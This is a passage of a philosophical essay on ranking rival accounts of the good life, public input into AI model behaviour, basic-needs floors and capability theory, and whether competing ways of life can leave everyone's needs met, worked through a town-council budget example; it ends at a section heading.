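Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy in August 2024. They asked 100 US residents about their views and used GPT-4o to answer the process's queries. The model did well at writing a statement for a given set of people but poorly at identifying which people could agree, so the researchers used a clustering method for the second task. The model's predictions of how people had rated five example statements were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

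The slate contained three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. The researchers showed it to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement in the way that made the ratings highest overall. Eighty-four of the 100 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote directly from all the responses. This difference is small for a sample of 100, so the main advantage of the more elaborate process is its guarantee.

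That guarantee leaves out small groups, even here. Five of the new participants gave the top rating to a statement on GPT-4o's slate that would make abortion a crime in all cases, and rated the statement they were assigned lower. The guarantee did not cover them because five is well short of 20.

A slate suits a council that wants to know which accounts of flourishing its residents hold. It can describe the achievement, fellowship and contemplation accounts in full, without merging them into one text. It doesn't rank them. An account that appears in three statements is more common than one that appears once, but isn't better for that reason. The town can afford only one plan, and a slate doesn't determine which, so the council could use it to learn what residents care about and then ask them to vote on plans.

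### Public input into how AI models behave

Two AI companies have used similar methods to help decide how their own models behave. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues worked with Anthropic to train a model on principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had some familiarity with generative AI. On the voting platform Pol.is, participants proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 principles.

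The researchers ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81, while one that everybody in one group and 60% of the other supports scores 0.60, even if the first group is much larger. The researchers took the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution for its models, which made the effective cut-off 0.723.

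This method does not satisfy unrestricted domain, because the votes record only whether people agree with each statement. Nobody can rank three statements, so majority cycles cannot arise. It also does not satisfy independence, since the groups depend on votes about every statement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the result as a kind of majority rule. The multiplication protects a minority from being outvoted only if the algorithm identifies that minority as a group. If the algorithm finds only two groups, 20 people who agree about one thing may not be identified as one.

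About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, the hardest problem for value pluralists.

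For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. A model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

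OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the exercise, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic. Two other ideas had considerable public support, but the company rejected more individually tailored political content because of the risk of mass targeting, and postponed erotica for adults until it had better safeguards. These decisions may well be sensible, but they show that the process gives up the Pareto condition, because the company could have refused a change even if every participant had wanted it.

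A ranking of responses also leaves out people's reasons. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria in a follow-up, *CoVal*. Participants had rated or written these criteria for 986 requests. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some criteria called for arguments on both sides and another called for a clear, one-sided stance. The researchers also made a shorter version by keeping up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. They acknowledge that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. The longer list is more useful to a council interested in rival accounts because it keeps the conflicting criteria.

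### Whether endorsement shows which account is right

None of these trials asked people to rank accounts of flourishing, though the methods could be used that way. Critics could then object that the result measures only popularity:

1. Each process ranks an account by how many people endorse it, or how strongly.
2. People can endorse a mistaken account of the good life and reject a correct one.
3. Endorsement is therefore evidence of which account is right only if people are more likely to endorse correct accounts than mistaken ones.
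4. Nothing in these processes ensures that they are.
5. So the ranking shows which account is popular, and may not show which is right.

The first premise describes the processes accurately, apart from the complication that people may endorse a statement only as a fair summary.

A desire theorist might challenge the second, since on that theory people's endorsement seems to help make an account right. But the desires that matter are each person's desires about their own life, so even a desire theorist has no reason to treat a majority's favourite account as right for everybody. If 60% of residents want a life of achievement, that does not make such a life good for a neighbour who wants quiet.

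The third premise is hard to deny, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth. Condorcet's jury theorem gives that premise some support. If 101 people each have an independent 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, and larger groups do better. But if each person has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. Under the theorem, groups are more reliable than their members only if those members are already better than chance, and there is no agreed way to check this for accounts of the good life. People's views also aren't independent, because neighbours often share a religion, a school or a newspaper.

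Discussion could improve people's judgement, but the convergence Tessler and colleagues found does not show that it did. Opinions might shift towards the majority whether or not the majority is right. The researchers also acknowledge that the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

If value pluralism is true, there may also be no single right account that even the wisest voters could find. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who presents an endorsement ranking as a discovery about the good. Endorsement may still be weak evidence that an account is right, because an account that almost nobody recognises after careful thought has probably missed something. A council that mainly wanted the truth would do better to weight accounts by how likely each is to be right.

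### Legitimacy as the purpose of the ranking

Defenders of these processes can accept all this and reply that the ranking is meant instead to produce a decision that people have reason to accept even when they think it is mistaken. The council has to spend the money on something, and its residents will go on disagreeing reasonably about the good life. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues similarly about AI. According to Huang, Liao and colleagues, he thinks the task is to find principles that are "widely held to be fair", not to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines. A fair process can help because people may accept its result even if they dislike some of the principles.

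This is a good reply, and it fits Rawls's view that citizens should not use political power to impose one reasonable doctrine on everyone. But it does not justify ranking the accounts. The council can choose a plan legitimately without deciding which account is best. The mixed plan beats every alternative even though it is not the best plan under any account. In private decisions, such as whether to take a distant job, a majority's opinion has no authority, so an AI adviser could not cite legitimacy as a reason to recommend the most popular account of flourishing.

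The reply also sets a standard that the existing processes only partly meet. Participants in OpenAI's exercise chose neither the requests nor the responses, and the company did not check its final proposals with them. OpenAI acknowledges that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy, because people find the automated parts hard to interpret. Huang, Liao and colleagues gave participants more control by letting them write the principles, though the researchers still decided which to remove and how many to keep.

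For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on the model's slate alongside statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a large group that the slate had failed to represent. People would not have to trust the model's predictions, because their votes would expose serious errors.

Even a fair vote can have an unacceptable result. The mixed plan wins every contest by two votes to one, but it gives the disabled resident only four of the five hours of care they need each week. None of the three backers considered this care when ranking the plans. If the resident also voted, and voted against the mixed plan, they could at most turn each of its wins into a tie. A majority can legitimately decide whether the town prefers festivals to retreats, but that does not mean it may leave someone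 without essential care.

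## Basic needs as a limit on every account

To stop a popular plan from leaving someone without essential care, the council could adopt a needs floor, a rule against choosing any option that leaves someone's basic needs unmet when it can avoid doing so. The floor would bind the followers of every account, so people with very different views of a good life would need to be able to accept its definition of basic needs.

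### What makes a need basic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* entry describes needs as *instrumental* when they matter only as much as the purpose they serve, such as an arsonist's need for a match or a Ferrari's need for new leather seats. The political theorist Brian Barry argued that all needs are like this, so the only interesting questions are about the purposes. The philosopher David Wiggins replied that "need" also has a *categorical* sense, in which the purpose is part of the word's meaning. People need something in this sense if they cannot avoid harm without it. It makes sense to ask what Mary needs a hat for, but it would be odd to ask why a baby needs a clean nappy.

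Barry can answer that avoiding harm is one more purpose. This dispute over the word "need" matters little, because almost everybody has reason to avoid serious harm, whatever their other aims. The harder question is what counts as harm.

In an influential 1991 account, Len Doyal and Ian Gough identified two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, which is the ability to deliberate and make decisions. To meet these needs, people require intermediate goods such as clean water, protective housing, health care, education and close relationships (summarised in Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021, *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*).

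This division helps explain how needs can be universal when people's lists of them differ so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines Bedouin who say they need camels and swords, and young New Yorkers who say they need good internet access. A camel and a railway may be local means of reaching food, work and other people. Internet access can turn from a luxury into a need once employers advertise jobs only online. But an item counts as a need only if people's health or autonomy would suffer without it, which might well not be true of the swords.

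Needs also differ from wants. Children often do not want the food they need, and adults want many things they do not need. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns notes that a theory based only on preferences cannot distinguish a preference for a minimal amount of water from a preference for wine and a jacuzzi. The town's votes had the same limitation, and the resident's care was left out.

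### From goods to real chances

Rawls held that everyone is entitled to certain *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. In a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen argued that Rawls was wrong to focus on goods, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) gives the example of a bicycle, which greatly extends what someone can do in the Netherlands but is much less useful in a desert.

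Sen uses *functionings* to mean the things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished. A person's *capability* is the range of functionings they could achieve and choose between. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally short of food, and so alike in that functioning, but they differ in capability because only the person who fasts could choose to eat.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice the practical obstacles in people's lives, groups the factors that turn goods into capabilities as personal, social or environmental. It also points out that people rarely write these obstacles down, so a model can miss them. For example, an AI tool could easily count a voucher for five hours of home care as five hours of care, even if no carer will travel to the resident's village.

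In setting a needs floor, the council can use the idea of need to decide what is important enough to protect, and the idea of capability to decide what it owes people, which is a real chance to have those things. Sen criticised the basic needs approach for focusing on commodities and treating people as passive, though Sabina Alkire, another capability theorist, thinks he misread it. Robeyns argues that theories of needs still separate what people cannot go on without from everything else, which the capability approach does not do. This distinction matters most when resources are scarce. Capability theorists can add it, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum does with a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and play, and a minimum level of each that governments must secure. Sen refuses to endorse a single list for every purpose and wants the people affected by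 a policy to decide.

### Whether a floor takes sides

In *Absolute Biological Needs*, McLeod (2014) argues that some needs do not depend on anybody's goals. A person needs water whether they live for achievement, fellowship or contemplation. If all basic needs were like this, a minimum standard based on them would be neutral between conceptions of the good. But three cases cast doubt on that idea.

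A believer needs a blood transfusion to survive and refuses it because she thinks accepting it would be a grave sin. If the council had to ensure that everyone's health needs were actually met, doctors would have to give her blood by force, acting on a view of harm that she rejects. An ascetic who eats very little raises the same problem. If people are owed only a real chance to meet their needs, the problem largely disappears. The hospital must offer the transfusion and the ascetic must be able to get food, but either may refuse. The believer still needs blood to stay alive. She disputes whether staying alive matters more than obedience, and the floor leaves that decision to her.

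The chance has to be real, however. If the believer's family would throw her out for accepting a blood transfusion, and she has nowhere else to live, we learn much less about what she values from her refusal. Social pressure can remove a capability as effectively as poverty can. But most communities put some pressure on their members, and there is no precise point at which a choice stops being free.

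The third case is a community that denies its girls schooling. Ratti and Graves describe a policy of compulsory education that fails partly because some neighbourhoods disapprove of girls staying at school until they are eighteen. Unlike the believer's refusal, this one is made by other people on the girls' behalf. The community's elders might argue that schooling harms girls by drawing them away from the only life that is good for them. Defenders of the floor can say that an educated woman is still free to choose a traditional life. The elders can reply that someone who has learned to question her faith cannot go back to never having questioned it.

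The elders are right that the floor is not neutral here. It requires people to accept that nobody may use their own view of the good as a reason to permanently close off another person's choices. Like the idea that people should leave their neighbours free to live differently, this is a moral commitment but not a theory of the good life. A follower of any of the town's three accounts could accept it, but someone who believes fathers should decide how their daughters live could not. The council would have to overrule him without claiming to be impartial between his view and everyone else's.

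Young children are also owed more than a real chance to have their basic needs met. A seven-year-old who refuses medicine has not made the kind of choice that justifies respecting an adult's refusal, so young children are owed the medicine itself.

The philosopher James Griffin raises a different worry, imagining a group of scholars who can have either a library extension or exercise equipment. Exercise is a need and the library is not, but the scholars would rather have the library, and it seems odd to give them what they value less. This is a good objection to forcing people to take what they need, but each scholar can give up only their own claim. If one of them has a heart condition and no other way to exercise, the rest may not give up that scholar's claim by voting for the library. Similarly, the disabled resident may turn down care, but the other residents may not do so on their behalf.

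The resident should also have some control over the care they accept. *Social Assistive Robotics*, an article on robots that help people with daily tasks, describes a hypothetical care home where a robot dresses disabled residents according to the institution's timetable, whether or not they want its help. The residents get dressed but gain no capability. The last column of the town's table could hide this problem, because it counts hours of care but doesn't show whether the resident can decide when they happen. Control over one's care also helps answer Adam Smith's complaint that dependency tends to "corrupt and enervate and debase the mind". The resident will depend on somebody in any case, but a service they can direct makes them less dependent on the goodwill of relatives or neighbours.

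### A formal version

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn these ideas into a model of how AI systems can help or wrong people. It has four parts:

1. A person has resources *x*, personal characteristics *c*, such as eyesight or literacy, and a society with conditions *s*, such as its roads and customs. A way of using the resources, *f*, produces a list of functionings, *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).
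2. The person's freedom, *Q*, is the set of all the lists they could achieve by choosing different resources and different ways of using them.
3. A function *r* converts each list into levels of basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten. A further list, *θ*, gives the minimum level of each capability for that person.
4. The person's *real freedom*, *Q*\*, contains only the options that reach every minimum at once: *Q*\* = {*b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) ≥ *θ*}.

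Everyone is entitled to at least one option in *Q*\*, so London and Heidari's first condition for a permissible interaction is that it must not empty this set.

The words "at once" matter because a person may be able to meet each need separately but not all of them together. Suppose the mixed plan gives the resident four hours of care, and they can pay for the fifth hour they need only with the money that heats their home. They can have enough care or a warm home, but no option gives them both, so *Q*\* is empty. A survey that asked about care and heating separately would miss this, because the resident could truthfully say yes to each question.

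The second condition protects people's own conceptions of the good. London and Heidari score each option separately on each of a person's goals, such as career and family life, without adding up the scores. The person's best options are those that no other option beats, by the same rule that let the council drop the grand parade. For each of these, an interaction must leave the person with an option that is at least as good on every goal. This seems too strict for a public budget. The town would violate the condition by closing a swimming pool to pay for home care if even one resident's best life depended on swimming there.

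The first condition works better as a limit on councils, because it protects only the minimum. But it is weaker than the needs floor, since it does not cover people whose *Q*\* is already empty. For them, London and Heidari require at least that the interaction not make matters worse. If the disabled resident now receives three hours of care, the mixed plan would pass that test by providing four. The needs floor still rules the plan out, because other plans provide five.

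The minimum can vary with a person's characteristics, but not with their wealth or their society. London and Heidari allow this variation because some people's disabilities are so profound that they cannot reach the usual level of certain capabilities, such as control over their environment. An official could abuse this by lowering the resident's minimum to four hours because five are expensive. That would misapply the model, which allows a lower minimum only when the person cannot reach the usual one, but in practice people often describe what is expensive as impossible.

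### Benefit, coercion, deception and paternalism

London and Heidari use the same sets to distinguish real help from other ways of changing someone's options. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone may add an option to *Q*, but for many users this is only a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit improves the person's access to basic capabilities or their best options. For an older woman in early cognitive decline, an AI system that plans affordable meals and keeps track of the shopping could improve both.

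Suppose her son installs a system that monitors her at home and reports to him. She understands the risks of living alone and values her privacy more than the extra safety. If he imposes the system because he thinks it is best for her, that is unjustified paternalism. If he threatens to stop helping with her shopping unless she agrees, that is coercion, because he gets his way by threatening to make her options worse when he has no right to do so. If he hides how much the system records, he deceives her by controlling the information she bases her choice on. She ends up with the same device in all three cases, so counting its benefits would not reveal the differences between them.

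Paternalism can be justified only under strict conditions. In London and Heidari's example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto a downtown train, and a friend who knows that he wants to go uptown pulls him off. This is justified because the friend knows what the man would choose if he were paying attention, the man does not realise that the train is going downtown, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off a train is not worse than going the wrong way. The doctors who want to give the believer blood cannot use this defence, because she is acting on her considered values and not out of ignorance. London and Heidari think justified cases are probably rare, and that AI systems should not in general be designed to act paternalistically.

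London and Heidari intend the model to give engineers and ethicists a shared vocabulary. They do not intend anyone to program it into a machine that checks compliance automatically, and they expect anyone who tries to face serious ethical and technical difficulties.

A later proposal puts more emphasis on measurement. According to the You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Capability-Sensitive Framework for AI*, Saptasomabuddha and colleagues (2025) proposed a "capability floor" in the journal *AI and Ethics*: no AI system should push anyone below the threshold for an essential freedom. They combine it with a "life-plan ceiling", which, despite its name, guarantees that people keep workable routes to their goals. The Capability-Coverage Ratio measures how far a system maintains or expands the affected population's access to essential capabilities, and the Life-Plan Alignment Score measures whether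 the system supports people's routes to their goals.

The encyclopedia presents the two measures as evidence that this kind of evaluation is technically feasible. But a population-wide ratio is a poor way to enforce a minimum for each person. If 999 of 1,000 residents keep every essential capability, coverage is 99.9%, and the one who doesn't may be the disabled resident. A council would also have to look at the worst individual result.

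### The town with a floor

A floor of five hours of care a week removes the institutes plan and the mixed plan. Only festivals and retreats remain.

Festivals then beats retreats by two votes to one. The floor ensures that the resident gets enough care, but it also removes the compromise, so the winning plan scores 0 on the contemplation account and leaves one group of townspeople with nothing they value.

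The council can avoid this by revising the budget to set aside the money and staff for five hours of care first, then dividing what is left between training, shared events and quiet places. This care-first plan scores 5 on each account.

| Plan | Achievement account | Fellowship account | Contemplation account | Weekly hours of care received | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 | No |
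| Festivals | 5 | 10 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Retreats | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Mixed plan | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Care-first plan | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |

Each account gives up one point compared with the mixed plan, and the resident gains the missing hour.

The order of these steps matters because the mixed plan scores higher than the care-first plan on all three accounts. If the council had eliminated inferior plans before applying the floor, it would have dropped the care-first plan, then rejected the mixed plan for providing too little care, and been left with festivals and retreats again. An AI system that selected proposals by predicting how the three backers would vote would make the same mistake. The council should set the floor before asking people or models for plans that respect it.

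The care-first plan does not win the vote outright. The contemplation backer prefers it to festivals, the fellowship backer prefers festivals, and the achievement backer is indifferent. It ties with retreats in the same way. To choose it over festivals, the council needs a further reason that the floor does not supply, such as the fairness principle that a shared budget should offer something to everyone who contributes to it.

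### Where to set the line

A threshold can settle many cases even if its exact level is unclear. Rejecting a plan that provides four hours and fifty minutes of care while accepting one that provides five may seem arbitrary, and Ratti and Graves note that even Nussbaum does not make clear how high her thresholds are. Two hours, however, is far too little for this resident, whatever the exact threshold.

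Some thresholds are also less arbitrary than they look. If the resident needs five hours of help to wash and prepare meals safely, a shorter visit schedule leaves one of those tasks undone. But where harm increases gradually, any exact figure is partly a convention, so the council might treat a narrow shortfall as a strong reason against a plan and keep an absolute ban for clear cases.

A convention is easy to manipulate. If the council had waited to see the scores, it could have set the floor at four hours so that the popular mixed plan passed. It should set the floor before anyone knows which plans will pass. Sen's view that the people affected should decide is attractive here, but a simple majority of residents would be tempted in the same way as the council. People who need the care should be able to challenge the figure, and a care professional could advise on what happens to someone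 who receives less.

### When needs exceed the budget

Critics also warn that meeting needs could take unlimited resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the examples of dialysis machines and organ transplants. If one resident needed a treatment that cost the town's entire budget, an absolute floor would require the council to pay for it and cancel everything else.

A defender can point out that the budget also has to meet other people's needs, now and in later years, so the floor itself gives a reason not to spend everything on one person. This works only while other basic needs could also use the money. If the alternative is festivals, the defender has to say either that no amount of achievement, fellowship or contemplation for the whole town can outweigh one person's very expensive need, or that the floor has great but not infinite weight. The second position seems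 more plausible, but it reopens the question of how much the town must gain before it may leave a need unmet. This difficulty does not excuse the mixed plan, since the care-first plan meets the resident's need with only a small loss on each account.

The floor does not help the council choose when no option meets everybody's needs, because it applies only when the council can avoid leaving a need unmet. For example, a second resident might need four hours of care when staff shortages leave only seven hours for both.

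| Division of seven hours | First resident (needs 5) | Second resident (needs 4) | People below the floor | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the first | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 hours |
| Favour the second | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 hours |
| Share the shortage | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 hour |

The total shortfall is two hours in both cases. A council that wants as few people as possible below the floor will fully meet one resident's needs. If it wants to limit the worst shortfall instead, it will split the shortage between the two residents, although both will then have too little.

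Counting people has a serious drawback as a general policy. Those just below the line are usually the cheapest to help, so the council could improve its figures by neglecting those furthest below it. The prioritarian principle avoids this because, as Kuppler and colleagues describe it, a benefit has more moral value the less its recipient already has. But a partial service is sometimes nearly useless. If three hours of care would not keep either resident safe, fully helping one may be better than helping both inadequately. The right rule depends on what the missing hours would do, and the council needs to choose one before a shortage occurs.

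### Small risks to many people

Real plans involve risk, but so far the table has shown each plan's effect on care as certain, and in London and Heidari's model an option is either available to a person or not. Suppose each festival gives every one of the town's 10,000 residents a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious injury. The chance that at least one resident is seriously injured is then about 10% for one festival and about 86% over twenty.

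A floor that prohibited any risk to basic needs would rule out the festivals, and probably every other plan, since builders have accidents and walkers drown in lakes. Doing nothing also carries risks. But if the council ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000, it could approve a long series of projects that together were almost certain to injure somebody.

One response is to limit both the risk to each person and the expected number of people harmed. The first limit protects individuals, and the second prevents small risks from adding up unnoticed. However, to set the second limit, the council must decide how many injuries a festival programme is worth, which is the kind of trade-off a floor was supposed to prevent.

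The idea of a real chance helps with some of these cases. A resident who can easily stay away from a festival still has the option of being safe, much as the person who fasts still has the option of eating. The idea does not help with risks that people cannot avoid, such as heavier traffic past their homes. These risks also differ clearly from the institutes plan, which would predictably deprive a particular person of essential care. A needs floor gives firm guidance on a plan like that, but for plans that only create risks, a council needs some way to weigh them.

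### Inequality above the line

The basic-needs floor belongs to sufficientarianism, a family of views on which justice is about everyone having enough. In the version Kuppler and colleagues set out, inequalities do not matter once everyone's basic needs are met, so there is no reason to care about the gap between millionaires and billionaires.

The philosopher Paula Casal objects that this view combines the claim that it is especially important for people to have enough with the claim that, once they do, it no longer matters how benefits are distributed. She argues that accepting the first does not commit anyone to the second. Suppose the town finds ten spare hours of care, and two disabled residents each already have the five hours they need. One is rich and buys another twenty privately, while the other has only the five. If only sufficiency matters, the council has no reason of justice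 to favour the poorer resident, which is very hard to believe.

Casal's objection succeeds against sufficiency as a complete theory of justice, but not against a floor that only rules options out, because the council can still use equality, fairness or priority for the worse off to choose among the remaining options. The town needs some such principle, since festivals and the care-first plan both meet the floor but only one of them gives anything to the residents who value contemplation.

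## Whether competition can leave everyone's basic needs unharmed

A floor on basic needs limits what the council may choose in a single decision. But the town's three accounts of the good will keep competing after the council passes its budget, and whether that competition endangers anyone depends largely on what they compete for.

### Agreement, members, resources and control

Accounts of the good can compete for people's agreement without harming anyone's basic needs. If a speaker persuades half the town choir that quiet attention matters more than company, nobody goes without food or care. Persuasion becomes dangerous when it misleads people about their needs, as when a preacher tells a diabetic that prayer can replace insulin. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), worried about persuaders who profit from the choices they encourage. He thought people must be free to gamble, but he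 found "considerable force" in the case against letting anyone run a public gambling-house. An AI company that earned money whenever its chatbot won a convert would be in a similar position to the gambling-house keeper.

Accounts of the good can also compete for members. A choir that loses its singers may have to close, which is sad, but everyone's basic needs are still met. Those needs are at greater risk when members rely on one another for care. If the younger members of a close-knit neighbourhood move away to train at the institutes, older people who relied on them for meals may go hungry, even though nobody has treated them unfairly.

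Competition for resources can directly leave basic needs unmet, because a carer staffing a festival cannot also help a disabled resident to wash. Competition for control, meaning the power to make the rules, is the most dangerous because the winning group can close its rivals' schools, stop people leaving, or redefine basic needs so that fewer people qualify for help.

People can lose a competition without harm to their basic needs. Mill points out that whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's disappointment. Society gives the losers no right to be spared this, and steps in only against fraud, treachery and force. That seems right for disappointment, but losing a fair contest may also leave someone unable to heat their home.

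### Mill's experiments and Nozick's framework

Mill wants ways of life to compete because people are fallible. Most of what they believe is only partly true, so he wants "different experiments of living", with the worth of each "proved practically" by those who choose to try it. Custom is some evidence of what works, but the people who formed a custom may have had narrow experience or misinterpreted it, and even a good custom may not suit a particular person. Someone who follows a custom only because it is the custom also gets no practice in choosing. Mill requires that people experiment at their own risk and do not injure others.

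Mill applied this to the Mormons, who had settled in a remote desert after mobs drove them from their homes. He strongly disapproved of their polygamy, which he thought chained half the community. He still denied that outsiders had a right to forcibly "civilise" them, as long as the Mormons attacked nobody and allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone dissatisfied.

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick proposes a political system in which the freedom to leave is central. People may form whatever communities they like, but nobody may force a vision of the good life on everyone else. A community may share all its property or restrict what its members read, because those who dislike the rules can live elsewhere.

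The philosopher Ralf Bader sets out the model behind this proposal in *The framework for utopia*. Everyone can imagine a world, whose inhabitants can imagine other worlds and move to them. A world is stable if none of its members can think of another stable world where they would rather live. In real life, communities take the place of worlds. People judge them by their own standards, so nobody has to choose a conception of the good for everyone in advance. In effect, the framework ranks ways of life by whether people stay.

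### Four conditions for harmless competition

These ideas suggest an argument that competition need not harm anyone's basic needs:

1. Every member of a community has a real option to leave.
2. Everyone has what they need, whichever account is winning.
3. No community may make outsiders bear the costs of its way of life.
4. No side can become strong enough to change these rules.
5. Therefore accounts of the good can compete without harm to anyone's basic needs.

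The argument may look circular because its second premise nearly states the conclusion, but the other premises help explain how the second could stay true. People who can leave are harder to mistreat, a ban on harming outsiders stops one community's success from creating need in another, and the last premise keeps the protections in place after someone wins. It is hard to say whether all four premises can hold at once for the people most at risk.

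### Whether people can really leave

People may stay in a community because moving is too expensive or because someone forces them to. As Bader argues, staying for either reason does not show that they think it is the best community available. A council that ranked communities by how few members left would reward the ones that made leaving hardest.

Poor people often have a formal right to leave a community but no practical way to do so. A disabled tenant might need a deposit for a new flat and lose her home care for months while another office reassesses her. The council could remove part of this obstacle by letting her entitlement to care move with her. People with money also form ties that make leaving hard, and Nozick concedes that it is fairer to tell someone not to join a community than to tell them to leave. He suggests that members could insist on a contract promising compensation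 if their community changes, but people with few alternatives have little power to demand one.

Converts may have joined under pressure. Suppose a homeless man enters a religious community because it offers the only free bed in town. After some years he may sincerely hold its beliefs, so asking him whether he is content would not reveal why he joined. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a large-scale case in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. This change is poor evidence that the new view persuaded people on its merits.

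Converts also need to be able to change their minds. Mill argues that a contract to become a slave should be void, because a person's continued choice of a way of life is the evidence that it is at least bearable, and a slave can no longer choose. By the same reasoning, no vow or debt should bind someone to a community for life.

Young children cannot leave. Nozick says that they must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he does not settle how. A post on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, adds that children whose parents have neglected their education would be unprepared to live anywhere else, as well as uninformed. Mill had already proposed that the state require every child to reach a certain standard, check this with public examinations, and fine fathers whose children cannot read. On religion and politics, the examiners would ask only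 what various people believe and on what grounds. Such a requirement would protect a girl whose community wants to end her schooling early, though its elders would object to the knowledge that made it possible for her to leave.

Future people cannot leave the world they will be born into, so the first premise can protect them only indirectly, if people alive now keep several ways of life going until future people are born.

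### Who looks after the people nobody wants

Nozick's framework does not guarantee that the second premise holds. Kukathas's *E pluribus plurum* quotes Nozick's statement that the framework "is equivalent to the minimal state". Such a state protects people from force, theft and fraud, but does not tax some residents to care for others. Communities could look after their own members, and charity might help everyone else. But a community that chooses its members has a financial reason to turn away the disabled resident, and each community can hope that another will provide the care.

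The guarantee therefore has to come from outside the competition. The town's care-first plan already provides one for home care. A similar guarantee of shelter would let the homeless man get a bed without professing any belief, so if he then joined the religious community, it would be for some other reason. It would also keep children's prospects from depending on their parents' choices, because a child in a failing community would have the same claim as one in a thriving community.

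An annual budget protects future people less well, because the council could spend the town's reserves on festivals and leave later residents unable to pay for care. Mill calls it "a moral crime" to have a child without a fair prospect of feeding and educating it. The same criticism could be made of a town that plans to grow while using up what its next generation will need.

### Costs that cross boundaries

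Taken literally, the third premise would prohibit almost everything, since even a popular new choir draws some singers away from other choirs. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give harder cases in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. Environmental groups lobby for rules that bind industries with other priorities, and indigenous communities try to make developers negotiate under traditional land tenure. Leibo and colleagues think a healthy society must often manage such claims rather than simply reject them.

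The argument requires only the narrower premise that no community may push outsiders below the level at which their basic needs are met. This premise is easier to accept but can still be hard to apply. If several retreat centres buy cheap land at the edge of town, rents may rise until poorer tenants have to leave. Each purchase is voluntary, and no single buyer has forced the tenants out. The council would have to respond to the combined effect, for example by protecting the tenants' housing.

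Converts who leave become outsiders, so under the premise their old community may not keep the savings they live on. The premise does not require anyone to go on speaking to them. Mill counts avoidance as a legitimate way to express disapproval, like advice and persuasion. But if people need close relationships, a former member whose whole family refuses contact may have lost something they need, and no official can order the family to be affectionate. The council can at most make sure other company is available.

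Parents sometimes treat their children as part of themselves rather than as outsiders. Mill rejects this, saying that a person should be free in his own concerns but not "in acting for another" on the pretext that the other's affairs are his own.

Future people are the easiest to burden, because they cannot object. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that groups suffering discrimination made progress partly by protesting and striking, which chickens in factory farms cannot do. They add that people may one day design digital minds that never complain. A council that relied on complaints to learn who was being burdened would also miss future people. It could appoint an official to represent them, who would have to guess much of what they will want.

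### Whether the rules can last

When an account of the good gains members, its supporters usually gain votes and money too, which help them recruit more people. If they gain control of the schools, they can also shape the next generation of voters. Mill feared this, so he wanted the state to enforce education but mostly not to provide it. He thought state schools should exist, if at all, only as "one among many competing experiments".

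The people whom the first three premises protect are poorly placed to defend the fourth. Poor residents have little money for campaigns, converts may depend on the group that wants to change the rules, and children and future people cannot vote. A body powerful enough to keep communities open, pay for care and prevent harmful costs is also powerful enough to abolish all three protections. Dividing its authority among courts, councils and inspectors reduces this danger but does not remove it. Policy can do a good deal to make the first three premises true, but the fourth is the least secure because it depends on how power happens to be distributed.

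### A contest that eats into care

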